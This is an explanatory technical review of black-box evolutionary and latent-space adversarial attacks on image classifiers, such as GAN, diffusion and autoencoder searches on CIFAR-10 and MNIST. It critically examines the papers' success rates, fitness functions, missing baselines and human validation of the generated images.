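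The search optimized SSIM, so an independent measure is more informative. Baia used MANIQA, a network trained on human ratings that scores a picture without using the original. The average score rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 for selected regions and from 0.65 to 0.66 for whole pictures, while the unaltered photographs scored about 0.70. The images became much more similar to their originals, and their colours were less washed out, but by this score they hardly looked better on their own. Baia regards human ratings as the best test of realism and leaves them to future work.

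A separate experiment on 80 photographs of faces shows how much the success rate can depend on how similar the altered image must be to the original. The goal was to make a classifier misread the person's emotion, again with SSIM as a second objective. The attack succeeded on 90% to 100% of the faces, depending on the number of filters and the inner search. When Baia counted only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8, the rate fell to between 70% and 75%.

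## What does searching a generative model's latent space change?

Searching a generative model's latent space avoids pixel noise, because the model generates the whole image, but its successes are harder to verify. A pixel attack starts with a photograph whose label is known, whereas a latent search usually starts with random numbers and a requested class, such as airplane. If the classifier then labels the image "bird", it may have misclassified an airplane, or the generator may have produced a bird. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), people checked such images on CIFAR-10 and confirmed only 5 of 69 apparent successes with one type of generative model and 37 of 87 with another.

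### Evolving 80 numbers instead of 3,072

Nesmachnow and Toutouh attack a CIFAR-10 classifier by evolving the 80-number latent vectors of a conditional GAN. In a run against airplanes, the generator receives each vector with the label "airplane" and returns an image. A ResNet56 classifier with 94.4% accuracy then assigns the image a probability for each of the ten classes, and a fitness function converts these probabilities into a score. The attacker doesn't need gradients from either network.

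A run starts with 100 random vectors, whose values are drawn from a standard normal distribution. To pick a parent, the algorithm draws three vectors at random and takes the fittest. Crossover cuts two parents at the same two places and swaps the segments between the cuts. Mutation applies normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm selects each new generation from both parents and children, and the run lasts 400 generations.

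Crossover should do less visible damage here than in GenAttack, because it mixes two latent vectors into a new one, from which the generator produces a single image.

### Both fitness functions reward doubt

Write $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities, and $p_k$ for the probability of the class that the generator was meant to draw. The two fitness functions, which the search maximizes, are

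$$f_1 = 1 - p_{(1)}$$

$$f_2 = 1 - \left(p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}\right) + 1 - p_k$$

These are the scores for some possible answers when the intended class is "airplane":

| Classifier's probabilities | Misclassified? | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane 0.98, bird 0.01 | No | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Bird 0.98, airplane 0.01 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Airplane 0.51, bird 0.49 | No | 0.49 | 1.47 |
| Airplane 0.5, bird 0.5 | Tie | 0.50 | 1.50 |
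| Bird 0.5, cat 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| All ten classes 0.1 | Tie | 0.90 | 1.90 |

$f_1$ does not depend on which class the classifier ranks first, so a confident error scores no better than a confident correct answer. $f_2$ separates those two cases, but it still gives a low-confidence correct answer a higher score (1.47) than a confident error (1.02). $f_2$ is highest when the classifier assigns equal probability to bird and cat and zero probability to airplane.

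That is a strange target for an attack meant to produce airplanes. A clear picture of an airplane might get that response from a flawed classifier, but so might a blob with wings and fur. Neither function measures whether the image is realistic or shows an airplane, so the attack depends on the generator for both.

### Results

The classifier mislabelled 58% of the images from searches with $f_1$ and 75% of those from searches with $f_2$. Airplanes were the easiest class to attack with either function, and trucks were the hardest.

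The searches also differed in how confident the errors were. Nesmachnow and Toutouh break the airplane results down by the probability of the winning wrong class:

| Fitness function | Misclassified airplanes | Winning probability above 0.5 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 305,578 | 27% | 9% |
| $f_2$ | 358,333 | 74% | 29% |

In almost three-quarters of the errors from $f_1$, no class had more than half the probability. Such uncertain outputs are what $f_1$ rewards, since its best possible image gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1. An attacker who needs the classifier to be confidently wrong should prefer $f_2$, though a function that directly rewarded confident errors would make more sense.

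Nesmachnow and Toutouh also compared the genetic algorithm with a local search over the same latent space. The local search mutates one vector at a time and restarts after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. With $f_2$ and the same number of evaluations, the local search found 2,193,465 misclassified images and the genetic algorithm found 2,990,348, or 36% more. They report the improvement as 26.65% because they divide the difference by the genetic algorithm's count.

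### What does the 75% count?

The 75% is a share of generated images rather than of attacked photographs, so it doesn't measure how many runs succeeded. The rate would be 75% if every run succeeded, but produced only correctly classified images for the first 100 generations and only misclassified ones for the next 300. It would also be 75% if three-quarters of the runs produced only misclassified images and the rest produced none.

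A long run can raise the rate by itself. On CIFAR-10, the average $f_2$ score climbed for about 50 generations, then stayed level for roughly the remaining seven-eighths of each run. Once the score levelled off, many of the vectors may have been closely related and produced similar images. Nesmachnow and Toutouh list diversity as a requirement for their attack, but they don't measure how much the images differ.

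The number of images is also puzzling. If 2,990,348 errors are 75% of the total, the total is about 4 million. The stated settings imply three times as many:

$$30 \text{ runs} \times 10 \text{ classes} \times 400 \text{ generations} \times 100 \text{ vectors} = 12 \text{ million}$$

Four million images would match ten runs per class instead of 30. The MNIST experiment has a similar gap between the stated total of 1.5 million images and the 6 million its settings imply. The stored images may exclude duplicates or parents that survived unchanged, or the final experiments may have been shorter than described. If the CIFAR-10 total were 12 million, the same number of errors would give a rate of 25%.

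More importantly, there is no baseline. Nesmachnow and Toutouh don't report how often the classifier mislabels images from random vectors, before any evolution. If that rate were 10%, the 100 starting vectors would produce about ten "attacks" on average, and the chance of getting at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9^{100} \approx 99.997\%$$

They chose their generator partly because classifiers labelled its images accurately, so they must have measured something close to this baseline. The local search is not a substitute for the baseline, because it also looks for images that confuse the classifier.

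Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that all the generated images had high visual quality and that people could classify them correctly. They describe no human study or other test behind this claim. Looking at 4 million images for one second each would take about 46 days without a break, so probably nobody checked them all. The paper shows ten successful attacks on airplanes and ten on trucks, far too few to support a claim about every image.

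### When the generator makes the mistake

A conditional generator sometimes produces an image of the wrong class or one that shows nothing recognizable. If the classifier's prediction then differs from the requested label, a program that compares the two labels records a successful attack. But the prediction may be correct, and the image is an adversarial example only if a person would see the requested class in it.

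Even a small error rate in the generator can account for many of the apparent successes. Suppose a generator is asked for 1,000 airplanes and gets 50 of them wrong, and the classifier labels all 50 as something else. If the classifier also misclassifies 5% of the 950 correct images, that adds about 48 real errors, so generator errors account for around half of the apparent successes. If it misclassifies only 1% of the correct images, the generator's share rises to about 84%.

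There is also some empirical evidence of this effect. In an earlier human study cited by *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), Riccio and Tonella found that misclassified artificial images were more often invalid when the classifier was of high quality.

Maryam and colleagues provide the best evidence on CIFAR-10. They ran the same genetic algorithm on three types of generative model: a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to encode images as vectors and decode them. The fitness score was the probability of the intended class minus the highest probability of any other class. The algorithm minimized this score and stopped at the first image with a negative one, meaning the classifier had misclassified it.

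They began with 100 images per model and discarded any that the classifier already got wrong. This prevents the crudest kind of false success, but the search can still turn a good drawing into a bad one. Two people therefore looked at each final image and either chose one of the ten classes or marked it as showing no real object. With the larger of two mutation sizes, the results were:

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Starting images classified correctly | Misclassified after the search | People saw one of the ten classes | People saw the intended class |
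|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1,024 | 39 of 100 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| GAN | 100 | 69 of 100 | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| Diffusion | 16,384 | 87 of 100 | 87 | 54 | 37 |

By the usual definition, all three attacks succeeded on 100% of the images they attempted. Counting only images in which people still saw the intended class, the rates were 10%, 7% and 43%. (The text claims that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but 37 against 5 is a little over seven times.)

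Human error explains only part of the drop. People mislabel some unaltered CIFAR-10 images too, and images on which the two people disagreed don't count as recognizable here. But in tests by Sharif and colleagues, people correctly labeled more than 90% of unaltered images. Two such people would both be right about 80% of the time if their mistakes were independent, far above 7% or 43%.

The starting images provide a baseline, which Nesmachnow and Toutouh's results lack. Before any search, the classifier mislabelled 31 of the 100 random GAN images. Its accuracy was only about 86%, so some of these were probably ordinary classification errors, but the rate is about twice what that accuracy would suggest. The classifier mislabelled 13% of the diffusion model's starting images, roughly as expected.

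Nesmachnow and Toutouh's 75% would fall to about 5% if the GAN's 7% applied to their images, and to about 32% if the diffusion model's 43% did. These figures only illustrate how much the correction could matter. Nesmachnow and Toutouh chose their generator for its visual quality, which may have made its mistakes rarer, but their search continued long after its first success, which may have made mistakes more common.

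### How mutation can push a generator too far

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) explains how repeated mutation can lead a genetic algorithm to badly generated images. A generator is trained to produce images from vectors with a certain distribution, usually a normal one. Each mutation adds noise, which spreads the vectors beyond that distribution, where the generator is less reliable. The fitness function doesn't penalize badly generated images, so the search can keep them as successes.

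They call a vector out of distribution if its squared length exceeds a limit that only 1% of ordinary vectors exceed. For Nesmachnow and Toutouh's 80 numbers, the average squared length is 80 and the limit is about 112. Suppose mutation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a tenth of the values. Each mutation then adds 8 to the squared length on average, so without selection, the average after $m$ mutations is

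$$80 + 8m$$

It reaches the limit after four mutations, and a run has 400 generations. Nesmachnow and Toutouh mention no cap on the values. The estimate wouldn't apply if their mutation replaces old values instead of adding to them, or if the 10% mutation rate refers to whole vectors. Selection could also hold back the drift, but only if strange vectors scored worse, and with $f_2$ they might well score better.

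Maryam and colleagues clamp each value to a normal range, which their preliminary tests suggested was essential. This is only a partial remedy, because a vector can have an unusual length even if every value in it is within range. Weissl and colleagues ran the diffusion version of this search on ImageNet for an average of 28 generations, and calculated that a vector had a more than even chance of ending up out of distribution.

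That limit is strict for long vectors, though. For a vector of 16,384 numbers, it is less than 3% above the average squared length, and a vector just past it needn't produce a bad picture. Larger mutations didn't clearly hurt the images in Maryam's tests either. On CIFAR-10, people saw the intended class in 43% of the diffusion model's misclassified images with larger mutations and in 37% with smaller ones. One possible reason is that larger mutations end the search sooner. The diffusion runs took about 14 generations on average with larger mutations and 86 with smaller ones.

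Another remedy is to pull vectors back toward the average vector $\bar{w}$, which is called truncation:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

At $\psi = 0.6$, a value that was 2 above average becomes 1.2 above average, which makes the pictures more typical and less varied. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this on a CIFAR-10 version of StyleGAN2, a more advanced GAN. Their method mixes features of another class into an image and uses a binary search, rather than a genetic algorithm, to find the smallest amount that changes the classifier's answer.

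Without truncation, people accepted 52% of the images as plausible members of their class, compared with 68% at $\psi = 0.6$. The counts were only 13 and 17, apparently out of 25 each, so the difference could be chance. The same change on MNIST raised the count from 11 to 20, which is more convincing. Average LPIPS between the accepted CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.424 to 0.383, so they were somewhat less varied with truncation.

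A search can also avoid adding noise. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) presents Mimicry, a multi-objective evolutionary search that mixes two StyleGAN vectors, one from the original class and one from the class the classifier ranks second. It evolves the mixing weights for different StyleGAN layers, some of which control shape and others texture or colour. One objective rewards a tie between the two classes, and the other rewards novel weights.

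Mimicry generates a new starting image whenever the classifier mislabels one, and it keeps its latent vectors between two that presumably produce good images. But if one vector produces a car and the other a truck, a mixture may really look like something in between. Such an image is reasonable output for a tool that looks for a classifier's decision boundaries, but it would be a poor adversarial example because people might hesitate over the label too.

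### Clare and Correia's 82%

Nesmachnow and Toutouh compare their results with an earlier latent search by Clare and Correia (2023), *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*. Nesmachnow and Toutouh give its success rate as 25–30% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. But Clare and Correia tested only on MNIST, leaving other datasets to future work, and their abstract reports a success rate of 82%. This discrepancy is another reason to treat Nesmachnow and Toutouh's second-hand figure for Wu and colleagues with caution.

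The 82% is a very different measure from the 75%. Clare and Correia's genetic algorithm doesn't use the classifier at all. It evolves vectors of 128 numbers and scores them with the GAN's discriminator, the network that learned to tell real images from generated ones:

$$f(z) = 1 - |L_D(G(z)) - 0.5|$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generated image and $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss on it. The aim is an image on the border between real and fake. With the usual loss function, a completely uncertain discriminator would have a loss of about 0.69, so 0.5 is only roughly on the border. This fitness depends on realism, unlike $f_1$ and $f_2$, but it favors borderline images over the most convincing ones.

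Each experiment generated 40,000 images, from ten digits, 40 generations and 100 vectors per generation. Clare and Correia then kept only images with a loss within 0.01 of the target that a first classifier had mislabelled with a probability above 0.5. They tested the remaining images on two other classifiers, one of which had a defence called defensive distillation:

| Stage | Average number of images | Share of those kept | Share of all 40,000 |
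|---|---|---|---|
| Kept after both filters | 616 | 100% | 1.5% |
| Mislabelled by the undefended classifier | 505 | 82% | 1.3% |
| Mislabelled by the defended classifier | 514 | 83% | 1.3% |

So the 82% means that images which had already fooled one classifier usually fooled another.

Generator errors could also produce a high success rate on new classifiers. If the generator draws a 9 when asked for a 4, any good classifier will label the image "9" and seem to have failed. Ordinary adversarial noise often works less well on a new classifier, as DeCoWA's results showed. A high success rate on new classifiers, including a defended one, is therefore ambiguous evidence. It would help to know which labels the classifiers gave and what people saw in the images.

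Clare and Correia acknowledge that the 616 images include some noise and some wrong digits. They argue that both are rare, because a map that places similar images close together showed no new clusters. That is decent evidence against a large number of noise images, but it can't rule out wrong digits, since a 9 generated by mistake would land among the other 9s.

The mutation settings also make generator errors likely. Every child mutates, and on average about 13 of its 128 values receive noise with a standard deviation of 3. This adds about 115 to the latent vector's squared length, which starts at around 128, so a single mutation nearly doubles it. The number of misclassified images rose over the generations, even though the search never used the classifier. This could be because the vectors drifted away from those the generator was trained on.

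### Starting from a real image

The label is more certain if the search starts with a real image. In *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm* (2022), Wang and colleagues use an autoencoder to turn an image $x$ into a code. The genetic algorithm evolves a perturbation $c$ of that code, and the decoder turns the result back into an image:

$$x' = \text{decode}(\text{encode}(x) + c)$$

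While the classifier is still right, the fitness rewards a smaller gap between its two highest probabilities. Once the classifier is wrong, the fitness becomes

$$F = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} - \alpha \lVert \text{decode}(\text{encode}(x) + c) - \text{decode}(\text{encode}(x)) \rVert_2 - \beta \lVert c \rVert_2$$

Unlike $f_2$, the first two terms reward a confident error. If the top two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, these terms add 0.97, while a tie between two wrong classes adds nothing. The other terms penalize changes to the image and to the latent code. Wang and colleagues report that most of their attacks fooled the classifier with a probability above 99%.

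The untargeted attack succeeded on all of the first 100 CIFAR-10 training images against a VGG-11 classifier with 92.39% test accuracy. Each attack ran 50 candidates for 150 generations, or up to about 7,500 images. It took three times as long as the Carlini and Wagner attack, a standard white-box method, and more than ten times as long as Boundary Attack, a standard black-box method. On MNIST, its perturbations were about three times as large as theirs.

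The 100% is a proportion of photographs, so it is easier to compare with pixel attacks than Nesmachnow and Toutouh's 75%. But an autoencoder doesn't reproduce an image exactly, so it can introduce its own errors. Wang and colleagues measure the change from the reconstructed image, not from the original photograph, so the reported size leaves out any blur or colour shift from the reconstruction. They also don't report how often the classifier mislabels a reconstruction before the search changes it, which a test with $c = 0$ would have shown. In Maryam's tests, the VAE's starting images were also reconstructions of real photographs, and the classifier mislabelled 61 of 100. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder may be much better, since they observed good reconstructions.

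Starting from a real image doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct, either. In one MNIST attack by Wang and colleagues, the upper part of a 9 disappeared and left something close to a 4, which they call invalid. Some of their other images looked like blends of two classes. The CIFAR-10 images became too distorted when $\beta = 0$, which removes the penalty on changes to the code, so the penalty evidently helped.

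Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly failed or distorted the picture too much. The exceptions involved similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decoder allows only certain patterns of change, which leaves fewer ways to reach an arbitrary class. GenAttack can add noise in any pattern, and it nearly always reached its random target classes. The restriction that prevents pixel noise may therefore also make targeted attacks harder.

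### Evolution with diffusion models

Diffusion models drew the best CIFAR-10 images in Maryam's tests, but they are slow. Each image took about 1.9 seconds to generate, compared with less than 2 milliseconds for the GAN. At 25 images per generation and about 14 generations, an average attack spends

$$25 \times 14.18 \times 1.9 \text{ s} \approx 11 \text{ minutes}$$

drawing pictures, if it draws them one at a time. The GAN needs about one second. An attacker who pays for each query might still prefer diffusion, because it needed roughly 355 queries per attack and the GAN needed about 645.

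The diffusion model's vector is also more than five times as long as the list of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the model's advantage can't come from having fewer numbers to search. A likelier reason is that Maryam and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion, a large model already trained on many other images, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10.

More recent work on diffusion attacks has mostly used gradients. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack as the first method to make adversarial examples with a diffusion model. DiffAttack converts a photograph into a latent code and follows the classifier's gradient back through the image generation process. *Latent Transfer Attack* also starts from an encoded photograph, but it takes its gradients from a surrogate classifier. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) adjusts the random noise from which the model generates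 an image. Its experiment excluded images that the classifier already misclassified, leaving 1,179 to attack.

Weissl and colleagues compared evolution and gradients directly, using ten ImageNet classes. Their method, HyNeA, adds a small trainable network to a diffusion model and adjusts it separately for each image. The evolutionary rivals were Mimicry, with its objectives changed to match HyNeA's, and GIFTbench, which is the diffusion version of Maryam's search. People judged whether each final image still showed its intended class and rated its realism from 0 to 1:

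| Method | Search | Images with the intended class | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | Gradients, diffusion model | 79% | 0.75 |
| GIFTbench | Evolution, diffusion model | 46% | 0.44 |
| Mimicry | Evolution, StyleGAN | 29% | 0.39 |

GIFTbench changed the classifier's answer in every ImageNet test, but people saw the intended class less than half the time. This is close to the 43% that Maryam and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. The comparison between GIFTbench and HyNeA is small. Only 20 people gave valid responses, and GIFTbench's scores come from four images because it could generate only two of the ten classes. HyNeA has access to the classifier's gradients and includes a penalty for changing the picture, so its lead over GIFTbench doesn't show how well a black-box attacker could do with the same diffusion model.
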